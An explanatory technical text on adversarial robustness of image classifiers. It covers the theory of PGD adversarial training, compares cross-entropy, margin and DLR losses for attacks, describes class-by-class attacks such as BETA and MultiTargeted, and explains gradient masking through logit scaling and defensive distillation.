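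On the right-hand side, $\delta^*$ is held fixed, although a small change in the parameters moves the attacker's best point. This movement doesn't affect the slope because, at a maximum, a small move by the attacker can't increase the loss to first order.

The three-input classifier confirms this. Its worst-case margin is $w \cdot x - \epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2| + |w_3|)$, so the worst-case loss can be differentiated directly. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, its gradient with respect to the weights is $-0.426$ times $(0.25, 0.05, -0.15)$, which equals the ordinary gradient at the altered input. One training step of size 1 changes the weights from $(2, -1, 1)$ to about $(2.106, -0.979, 0.936)$ and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.554 to 0.539.

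The attacker can reverse the sign of the second and third inputs, which are smaller than 0.25, but not the first. Training on the altered input therefore shifts weight towards the first input and away from the other two. A training step on the unaltered input would have increased the size of all three weights.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and many contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Both create kinks where the loss has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks are harmless because they take up no volume, so training will practically never land on one.

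PGD also finds only a local maximum, and a higher one may exist elsewhere in the set. Mądry and colleagues reply that the point is still the highest in some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This result is much weaker because it does not cover the loss outside the region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient in min-max training can be misleading if the attack falls well short of the maximum. However, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that, under further assumptions, training converges if every attack comes close enough to the maximum. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, although it still requires a continuously differentiable function.

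A subtler problem arises when two altered versions of an image tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed that this is false. Suppose the loss has gradient $(1, 3)$ in the parameters at one of the tied versions and $(1, -3)$ at the other. Training on the first version moves the parameters along $(-1, -3)$. This lowers the first loss at a rate of 10 but raises the other at a rate of 8, so the worst-case loss goes up, however small the step. A small step along $(-1, 0)$ would lower both losses.

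The original proof relied on the inference that, because a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, a step the opposite way lowers it. This holds for a smooth function, but when several perturbations tie for the maximum, the worst-case loss can rise in both directions. Volkan Cevher, one of Robey's co-authors, gives a simple example in a talk, where the loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, which rises on either side of $\theta = 0$, even though the gradient at the maximiser $\delta = 1$ suggests that lowering $\theta$ would reduce it.

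Exact ties may be rare in practice, but training steps have a finite size, so near-ties can have the same effect. Latorre and colleagues propose another way of computing the update. It made networks robust faster early in CIFAR-10 training when they had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still worked better, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The case for training on PGD images therefore rests mainly on experiments.

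### How close PGD came to the maximum

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds nearly the highest loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, roughly as far apart as random points in the set, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find much higher values, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist where gradient methods would rarely find them.

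This result is less reassuring about applying Danskin's theorem, because many separate maxima with similar losses are near-ties that can send a training step in the wrong direction. Maxima with similar losses can also give different predictions. On their MNIST network, one run of 40-step PGD left accuracy at 93.2%, and 20 restarts lowered it to 90.4%, so the extra starts found adversarial examples for about 280 more of the 10,000 test images. If an image's local maxima lie near the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can determine whether the prediction is wrong.

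Their main results in 2017 were a measured robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They also released networks trained in the same way and invited others to attack them. Gowal and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the released MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.18%, and that of the CIFAR-10 network from 45.21% to 44.03%. Most of the reduction on MNIST was possible without their new method, since a well-tuned PGD attack with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps lowered accuracy to 88.21%. The best entry on the public leaderboard for the MNIST network, *mnist challenge* (2017), lowered it to 88.00% in August 2021. The organisers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022.

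PGD was not quite the strongest possible attack, but four years of attempts to improve on it lowered the measured accuracy on MNIST by only 1.6 percentage points. By contrast, stronger attacks removed most of the measured accuracy of defences such as PixelDefend.

### One loss for two players

Attackers and defenders both need a smooth stand-in for the 0-1 error, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require them to use the same one.

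Using the training loss was convenient for the attacker because the code for its gradient already existed. Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the loss used to train the network. Using the same loss also simplified adversarial training, where a 7-step attack followed by a parameter update takes eight gradient computations of the same function.

Sharing a loss also makes the game zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Danskin's theorem depends on this because the gradient at the altered image is the gradient of the worst-case loss only if the attacker maximised the same function that the defender is minimising. If the attacker had maximised the margin loss instead, the altered image might not have the highest cross-entropy, and the theorem would not apply to the defender's update.

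Early tests gave attackers little reason to switch from cross-entropy to the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy was 45.8% after 20 steps on cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps on the margin loss. On the MNIST leaderboard, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.62% with cross-entropy and 89.71% with the margin loss. With only two classes, as in the worked example, a perfect attacker would do equally well with either loss, because both are highest where the margin is lowest.

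Cross-entropy also gives the defender a guarantee that if training makes the true worst-case loss small, the robust error will be small too. This follows from the upper bound in the previous section. Mądry and colleagues gave this guarantee as a main reason for studying the min-max problem.

A defender can limit the error by minimising an upper bound on it, but an attacker who maximises that bound may not cause an error. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise a different function from the one the defender minimises. They also argue that training on the maximum cross-entropy loss does not guarantee better robustness. This objection is fair when the true worst-case loss stays high, but it goes too far when that loss ends up small, because the bound then still limits the robust error.

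## When the highest cross-entropy is not a misclassification

A PGD attack on cross-entropy can fail because it does not reach the highest loss in the perturbation set. More steps or restarts may fix that. The attack can also fail after reaching the highest loss, because the model classifies that point correctly. More computing time does not help then, since the attack has already maximized its objective.

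This cannot happen with two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin and is highest where the margin is lowest. The same is true of the margin loss and every other strictly decreasing function of the margin. If any point in the set has a negative margin, the point with the lowest margin does too, so a perfect attacker who maximises any of these losses finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

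With more classes, cross-entropy depends on the gap between the true class $y$ and every other class:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\,z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

The margin depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class, while cross-entropy depends on a sum over all the wrong classes. An attacker can raise that sum by bringing the scores of many wrong classes fairly close to the true class's score without any of them exceeding it.

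### A correct prediction with the higher loss

Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of class probabilities. With ten classes and finite numbers, their example looks like this:

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Probability of one wrong class | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Probability of each of the other eight | 0.10 | 0.00125 |
| Prediction | correct | wrong |
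| Cross-entropy | 2.207 | 0.713 |
| Margin loss | −0.095 | 0.020 |

Suppose the perturbation set contains two points, A and B. At A, the model is almost undecided between ten classes but slightly favours the correct one. At B, it is almost undecided between two classes and slightly favours the wrong one. Cross-entropy is higher at A, so an attacker who maximises it picks A and reports a failure, while an attacker who maximises the margin loss picks B and finds an adversarial example.

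Robey and colleagues add that the cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large while the prediction stays correct. That is true only if the number of classes $K$ can grow too, because a correct prediction's loss never exceeds $\ln K$. A correct prediction's loss can exceed a wrong prediction's loss by at most 1.609 with ten classes, and by at most 6.215 with the 1000 classes of ImageNet.

The cap of $\ln K$ also limits which adversarial examples a perfect cross-entropy attacker can miss. If the strongest wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by $\ln(K-1)$ or more, the loss is at least $\ln K$, and no correctly classified point can have a higher loss. With ten classes, the attacker can therefore fail only on images where no allowed perturbation gives a wrong class a lead of 2.197 or more, which are images it can push only slightly over the decision boundary. On ImageNet the corresponding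 lead is 6.907, so the attacker could miss examples that are much further over the boundary.

Robey and colleagues show that a model can produce this conflict, which two lists of probabilities alone do not prove. Their example is a linear classifier with two inputs, three classes and logits $(-x_2,\ -x_1,\ x_1)$. The first class is the true one. The unaltered input is $(0, -1)$, which gives logits $(1, 0, 0)$, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

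- **Maximising cross-entropy** leads to $(0, -0.2)$. The logits there are $(0.2, 0, 0)$, the loss is 0.970 and the prediction is still correct.
- **Maximising the margin loss** leads to $(0.566, -0.434)$ or to its mirror image. The logits at the first of these points are $(0.434, -0.566, 0.566)$, so the third class wins, although the cross-entropy is only 0.920.

Raising $x_1$ raises one rival class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. These effects nearly cancel in the sum of exponentials, so the cross-entropy attacker uses the whole budget to lower the true class's logit. If the attack starts at the unaltered input, it moves along the line $x_1 = 0$ and the model classifies every point on its path correctly, so checking the intermediate points would not find a misclassification. The attack fails for every budget between 0.707, where adversarial examples first appear, and 1,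 where the true class's logit has fallen to the level of its rivals.

### What a perfect margin attack guarantees

Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns the highest margin loss in the perturbation set,

$$\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)}\ \max_{j \neq y}\ \big(z_j(x') - z_y(x')\big)$$

and it says that this number is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the maximum is positive. At the point that attains it, some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class, so the model misclassifies that point and it is an adversarial example. Now suppose instead that an adversarial example exists. Some wrong class beats the true class there, so the margin loss at that point is positive, and the maximum over the whole set is at least as large. (Robey and colleagues count a tie as correct. If a tie counts as an error, "positive" becomes "zero or more".)

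The argument holds for any network architecture, as long as a maximum exists. Continuous logits and a closed, bounded perturbation set guarantee this. With three or more classes, cross-entropy has no comparable threshold, because the losses of correct and wrong predictions overlap.

The proof also uses only the sign of the margin loss. Any function that is positive on misclassified points and zero or negative elsewhere has the same guarantee. The 0-1 error is one such function, although its gradient is useless. The proposition therefore identifies objectives whose exact maximum is a misclassified point if the perturbation set contains one, but it doesn't establish that a gradient attack can find that maximum.

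### One search for each wrong class

The attacker can take the two maxima in either order. Instead of following whichever rival is currently strongest, the attack can fix a wrong class $j$, search for the point where $z_j - z_y$ is largest, and repeat this for every other wrong class. Robey and colleagues call their version BETA, for Best Targeted Attack:

1. Set up a separate perturbation of the image for each wrong class.
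2. For each wrong class $j$, compute the gradient of $z_j - z_y$ at that class's perturbed image.
3. Move the perturbation along this gradient with a standard optimiser, then project the image back into the perturbation set and the valid range of pixel values.
4. Repeat the gradient and the move a fixed number of times.
5. Compare the final logit differences and keep the perturbation with the largest one.

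BETA ran for 30 steps from a single start on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On the strongest model, measured robust accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under the full AutoAttack, a difference of nine images in 10,000. AutoAttack gave the lower accuracy on all nine models, by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, but BETA was about five times faster on average. Part of the speedup comes from shorter runs, since AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

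AutoAttack includes a targeted form of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. This targeted attack aims at one wrong class at a time. Robey and colleagues ran it alone for 30 steps, and it equalled or slightly beat BETA on all nine models. BETA's results are therefore good evidence for searching class by class, but they don't show that BETA does it better than earlier attacks.

Gowal and colleagues published this idea in 2019 as MultiTargeted, in which each PGD restart targets a different wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already described an untargeted attack as a substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result, one that needs less computation but is often less accurate.

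### Exact maxima and local ones

Gowal and colleagues separated the classes for a different reason. Even when the margin loss is the right objective, a gradient attack can get stuck at one of the loss's local maxima, and this happens in models as simple as a linear classifier with one input.

Suppose the attacker may shift the input by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Let the first rival's logit minus the true class's be $0.9\delta - 1$, and the second rival's be $-1.1\delta - 1$. The first gap is at most −0.1, at $\delta = 1$, so the input is never misclassified as the first rival. The second gap reaches 0.1 at $\delta = -1$, where the input is misclassified. The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps, so it rises in both directions from $\delta = 0$. A run that starts at a positive $\delta$ therefore ends at $\delta = 1$, where the input is still correctly classified. The attack succeeds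 half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two. MultiTargeted uses a separate run to maximize each rival's gap. Each gap is linear in $\delta$, so no run can get stuck at a lower local maximum, and the run for the second rival always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues ran a million trials with random three-class linear classifiers. Ordinary PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example for 96.16% of the inputs that had one. When only one wrong class was reachable, the rate fell to 92.39%. Good classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary PGD tends to be less reliable on models that look more robust.

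Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear model if the perturbation set is convex and there is a run for every wrong class. Robey and colleagues point out that this theorem covers only linear models, whereas Proposition 1 covers any model. But the theorem establishes that gradient steps will reach the maximum, and Proposition 1 establishes what the attacker may conclude after reaching it.

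Neither result guarantees success on deep networks, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Gowal and colleagues ran ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted 180 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. MultiTargeted used 20 runs per wrong class. They tuned ordinary PGD separately and allowed it to use the margin loss, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of targeting the wrong classes one at a time.

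| Network | Accuracy under ordinary PGD | Accuracy under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, similar size, trained by Gowal and colleagues | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, smaller, trained by Gowal and colleagues | 74.13% | 73.56% |

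MultiTargeted was stronger on both CIFAR-10 networks and the small MNIST network, and weaker on the two larger MNIST networks. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to how close to linear each network is inside the perturbation set. They sampled logit gradients at many points around test images and found that the gradients pointed in fewer distinct directions on the CIFAR-10 networks than on the MNIST ones. The small MNIST network was also closer to linear than the larger two. On a strongly curved network, the search for one class has local maxima of its own, and many starts with a single loss can work better for the same amount of computation.

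Robey and colleagues report a similar reversal for a ResNet-18 trained on PGD images. On the checkpoint that had done best on held-out data, ten steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 46.74%, and ten steps of BETA reduced it to 43.64%. At the end of training, PGD reduced accuracy to 39.90% and BETA to 40.21%, although BETA computes nine times as many gradients per step on CIFAR-10. An exact maximiser of the margin loss would have reduced accuracy at least as much as PGD did.

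The choice of attack can also change how models compare. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks by Xie and colleagues, a standard one and one with added denoising layers. The denoising network appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two appeared equally robust under MultiTargeted. Xie and colleagues had shown that the denoising network was stronger against attacks with random targets, which suggests that it has fewer reachable wrong classes. Ordinary PGD misses the most adversarial examples when few wrong classes are reachable.

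### Seven objectives compared

The margin loss owes its other name, CW loss, to an experiment that Carlini and Wagner ran in 2016. They studied targeted attacks that look for the smallest successful change, with no fixed budget. For a target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$\lVert\delta\rVert + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

where the first term is the size of the change, $f$ is the attack objective and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. They required $f$ to be zero or negative exactly when the model predicts $t$, which is the targeted counterpart of the sign property in Proposition 1, and compared seven candidates.

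For each candidate, they attacked 1,000 random MNIST cases, trying 20 values of $c$ in a binary search with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each. They also compared three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The table gives results for one, a change of variables that makes invalid values impossible. In the table, $p$ denotes probabilities, $z$ logits, and $L_t$ the cross-entropy of the target class. Softplus is $\ln(1+e^u)$, a smooth version of $\max(u, 0)$. Distortion is the Euclidean length of the change, averaged over successful attacks only.

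| | Formula as printed | Success, random target | Mean distortion | Success, hardest target | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-L_t + 1$ | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$ | $\max(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t,\ 0)$ | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t) - \ln 2$ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$ | $\max(0.5 - p_t,\ 0)$ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
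| $f_5$ | $-\ln(2p_t - 2)$ | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| $f_6$ | $\max(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ 0)$ | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t) - \ln 2$ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The low distortions of $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ are misleading, because these objectives succeeded only on the easier cases. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, the logit margin $f_6$ needed the smallest changes, and cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger for random targets. The objectives ranked the same on CIFAR-10.

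Only $f_2$, $f_3$, $f_6$ and $f_7$ meet Carlini and Wagner's requirement when there are more than two classes. The other three depend only on the target class's probability, which does not always determine the predicted class.

The success rates fit poorly with the argument about exact optima. The probability margins $f_2$ and $f_3$ have the right sign at every point but failed on more than half of the random targets, while cross-entropy, which does not always have the right sign, never failed. For an attack that follows gradients, useful gradients along the path matter more than a correct optimum.

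Carlini and Wagner also explain the logit margin's success by its slope. They moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, so the target's probability followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. With an objective such as $f_4$, the constant $c$ has to be very large to get the attack moving, and for $f_4$ it averaged about a million. Once the probability starts to rise, the same constant makes the objective outweigh the distance term, and the attack takes large, wasteful steps. The slope of the logit margin changes much less, so one moderate constant works throughout.

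They applied the same reasoning to cross-entropy, and there it is doubtful. If the target's probability is 0.001, the slope of $f_4$ in the target's logit is about −0.001, but the slope of the target's cross-entropy is −0.999. The logarithm cancels the flat part of the curve. (An untargeted attack on a confident model does face a tiny cross-entropy slope, because the true class's probability is already close to 1.)

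The printed formulas add to the doubt. Minimising $f_1$ as written would increase the target's cross-entropy, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If $f_5$ was meant to be $-\ln(2p_t)$, it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have performed like a correctly signed $f_1$, but its results were close to those of the logit margin. The experiment is strong evidence for using logits over raw probabilities, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

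A later paper, *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020), supports this reading. It shows that when a model is confident in its current prediction, the gradient of the target's cross-entropy is approximately the gradient of the current class's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit. This difference is also the gradient of $f_6$, so both attacks start in the same direction. The cross-entropy gradient fades only when the model predicts the target class with high confidence.

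They then made 1,000 adversarial examples with each of several losses on an ImageNet network, scaling each step so that every loss changed the image by the same amount. Cross-entropy changed the prediction after 55 steps on average, and the margin loss after 95. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total change, measured by Euclidean distance. However, their margin loss modified Carlini and Wagner's by reweighting its two logits to aim for a lead of 20, which is far more than misclassification requires.

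PGD with a fixed budget has no distance term and so no constant $c$ to balance, and its sign steps ignore the size of the gradient unless rounding has reduced it to zero. Carlini and Wagner's main reason for preferring the margin loss therefore doesn't apply to PGD. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well in PGD on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single choice on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models, and that using both losses in turn always produced a stronger attack than using either alone.

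### The cost of separate searches

Running a separate search for each wrong class multiplies the work by nine on CIFAR-10 and by 999 on ImageNet. Testers can save time by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. When Gowal and colleagues limited MultiTargeted to the top two wrong classes, it still beat ordinary PGD with the same computing budget on all three of their ImageNet networks and on three of four CIFAR-10 networks.

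Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, looked for a single search that comes close to the class-by-class result. They combined cross-entropy with the DLR loss, which is a rescaled margin loss. These are their figures for the CIFAR-10 network on which BETA had reached 70.78%:

| Attack (100 steps, one start) | Measured robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
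|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 73.48% | 1,370 |
| APGD with DLR loss | 71.61% | 1,374 |
| Cross-entropy to initialise, then DLR loss | 71.01% | 1,371 |
| The same, with a few extra steps to choose a better start | 70.74% | 1,372 |
| Targeted APGD | 70.73% | 9,897 |

The extra steps move the image away from the class that the model ranks tenth, and they stop once the class in that position no longer changes much between steps. The attack came within one image in 10,000 of the targeted attack's result and took about a seventh of the time. It did less well on a data set of photographed house numbers, where it left the model with 64.72% accuracy, against 64.02% for the targeted attack. Reversing the order, with the DLR loss first and cross-entropy for the main search, did worse on the CIFAR-10 network, at 72.88%.

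Adding the cross-entropy attack to the targeted one did not lower the 70.73% accuracy, so the targeted attack broke every image that cross-entropy broke and another 275 of the 10,000. The cross-entropy run may have missed some of those 275 because the point with the highest cross-entropy is correctly classified, as in the linear example, and others because it stopped at a local maximum. We cannot tell these cases apart from accuracy figures alone.

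## When the loss gives the attacker no usable gradient

Exactly maximising the margin loss would find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but PGD can only follow the gradient. On some networks the computed gradient is zero at almost every pixel value, so the attack barely moves. On others the gradient leads to a correctly classified point, although a misclassified one lies in the opposite direction. Both are forms of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not help an attack find them.

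### The gradient of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy equals $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its slope in a wrong class's logit is that class's probability $p_i$, and its slope in the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$. The chain rule turns these into a gradient in the pixel values:

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, so the same gradient is also

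$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's probability. For the cat picture with logits (3, 1, 0), the weights are 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for ship.

The weights on the logit-gap gradients add up to $1-p_y$, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If the true class has a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the loss with respect to any pixel is at most a thousandth of the largest logit-gap gradient for that pixel, in magnitude. An attack usually starts from a correctly classified image, so it often starts where the gradient is smallest.

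PGD's sign steps still work when gradients are tiny. But if the software rounds a pixel's gradient to exactly zero, the gradient has no sign, and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

### What happens when the logits grow

Multiplying all the logits by one positive constant changes no decision, but it changes the weights a great deal.

| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Dog's weight | Ship's weight | Dog's share of the total | Margin loss | DLR loss |
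|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.320 | 0.289 | 52% | −0.2 | −2/3 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.114 | 0.042 | 73% | −2 | −2/3 |
| (30, 10, 0) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | nearly 100% | −20 | −2/3 |
| (300, 100, 0) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹ | nearly 100% | −200 | −2/3 |

Neural networks commonly compute in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Both weights in the last row are smaller than this, so they become zero (underflow). The cat's probability rounds to exactly 1, so the whole gradient is zero.

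In the row for (30, 10, 0), part of the gradient is already lost. Single precision can store the dog's weight, but it rounds $1 - 2.1\times10^{-9}$ to 1, so software that follows the first formula above computes $p_y - 1 = 0$. The attack still pushes the dog's logit up but no longer pushes the cat's down.

In the first row, the logits are small, so cross-entropy weights the wrong classes almost equally and the attack pushes towards dog and ship at once. An attack in this setting can raise the loss without ever changing the prediction, even though the gradient has not vanished.

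### Rescaling a real network

Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. They divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031, on 1,000 test images. They recorded the robust accuracy and, for the correctly classified images, the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero. With the original logits, nearly every entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits, with no other change to the attack, gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

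Croce and Hein's results on the full test set show that the original attack had failed almost completely. The network classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. They attacked it with cross-entropy using six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) and their own adaptive version, APGD. All seven attacks lowered the accuracy to 78.94%. We would expect identical results if the attacks hardly moved from their random starting points. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 40.22%.

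*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) measured the gap between the two largest logits on the same network. Many were in the thousands, and some reached about 25,000. The exponential of minus the gap underflows once the gap exceeds about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision. Double precision would therefore not have prevented underflow for these gaps. Dividing the logits by 1000 reduces even the largest gaps to about 25.

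*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that GAIRAT, a CIFAR-10 defence that weights some training images more than others, is susceptible to attacks that scale the logits.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, produced oversized logits through its training procedure. It uses a softmax with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before they are exponentiated.

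1. Developers train a first network at a high temperature, for example 100, and record the probabilities it gives to each training image.
2. They train a second network, also at temperature 100, to reproduce those probabilities.
3. They deploy the second network at temperature 1.

At temperature 100, a network needs logits of (300, 100, 0) to produce the probabilities that (3, 1, 0) would give at temperature 1. Training therefore makes the logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the developers set the temperature back to 1. The deployed network's probabilities are then almost all 0 or 1, and a gradient computed through the softmax vanishes.

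Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from about 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks with a loss computed on the logits and succeeded every time, as they had on ordinary networks. An attacker who wants to use cross-entropy can divide the logits by the training temperature, which undoes the last step of the defence.

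### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that neither shifting nor rescaling the logits would change it. With $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$, $\pi_3$ for the classes with the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits, it is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss, so the ratio is positive only if the prediction is wrong, and maximizing it exactly gives the same guarantee as maximizing the margin loss exactly. The denominator is also a difference between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit or multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change the ratio. For a correct prediction, the loss lies between −1 and 0.

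The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit in its denominator because using the second-largest would give zero gradient on correctly classified images. On those images, $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$ equals the margin, so the ratio would always be −1. The loss therefore needs at least three classes.

The third logit also changes the direction of the attack. At (3, 1, 0), the slopes of the DLR loss in the cat, dog and ship logits are −1/9, 1/3 and −2/9, whereas those of the margin loss are −1, 1 and 0. The DLR attack mainly raises the runner-up's logit, but it also lowers the third class's, which cross-entropy would raise. Croce and Hein wanted this bias towards points where the true class and one rival are close together and ahead of the rest. The drawback is that lowering the ship logit from 0 to −3 raises the DLR loss from −0.67 to −0.33 without bringing the prediction any closer to changing.

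The targeted version aims at one wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

With the original denominator, the loss would again be stuck at −1 if $t$ were the third-ranked class. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator prevents this. Suppose a fourth class, truck, has a logit of −1 and the target is ship. The loss is then $-3/3.5 = -0.857$, and it changes as the ship logit rises. This version needs at least four classes.

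Scale invariance matters less for PGD than the Atzmon network might suggest. The margin loss isn't scale-invariant, but multiplying it by 100 doesn't change the sign of any slope. On that network, the best fixed-step PGD attack lowered accuracy to 40.21% with the margin loss and 44.45% with the DLR loss. The DLR attack was also much more sensitive to the step size, and its weakest version left accuracy at 57.45%. Croce and Hein worry that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin loss's gradient too.

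Rescaling does not help if the classifier itself is discontinuous. Xiao and colleagues built such a defence with k-winners-take-all layers, which keep the $k$ largest values in a layer and set the rest to zero. The output jumps whenever a small change in the image alters which values are kept, and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. APGD lowered this CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores, lowered it to 20.44%. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

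### When one logit's slope outweighs the other's

A gradient can also mislead an attack without vanishing. The margin loss is $z_{max} - z_y$, where $z_{max}$ is the largest wrong logit, so its gradient is the sum of two others. One raises the largest wrong logit, and the other lowers the true class's logit.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks where the gradient of one term in the margin loss outweighs the other's and sends the attack the wrong way. Its example is a classifier with one input and two classes. The input starts at 0, where the prediction is correct, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and 2. From 0, moving right lowers the true class's logit, and moving left raises the other logit. The first slope is steeper, so the attack goes right and ends at 2, where the prediction is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, where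 the margin loss is highest. Maximizing the loss is therefore the right objective, but an attack that follows the gradient from 0 moves away from the maximum.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance on an image using only the pixel values where the gradients of $z_{max}$ and $-z_y$ have opposite signs. They add up the absolute gradients of the margin loss where the $z_{max}$ gradient is larger in magnitude, do the same where the $-z_y$ gradient is larger, and divide the larger total by the smaller. Suppose the gradients at three pixel values are (−1, 2, 1) for $z_{max}$ and (4, −1, 3) for $-z_y$. The third value is excluded because both gradients are positive. The margin loss has a gradient of 3 at the first value, where the $-z_y$ gradient is larger, and 1 at the second, where the $z_{max}$ gradient is larger, so the ratio is 3.

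They then ran 20-step PGD on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, using cross-entropy, the margin loss and each of the margin loss's two terms alone. On a network with standard adversarial training, which had a low ratio, each term alone made a weaker attack than the full margin loss, as expected, since it leaves out half of the objective. On the other four, which had high ratios, maximising $z_{max}$ alone worked better than maximising the margin loss. Cross-entropy performed about as well on these four as $-z_y$ alone, which suggests that the true class's logit dominated its gradient too.

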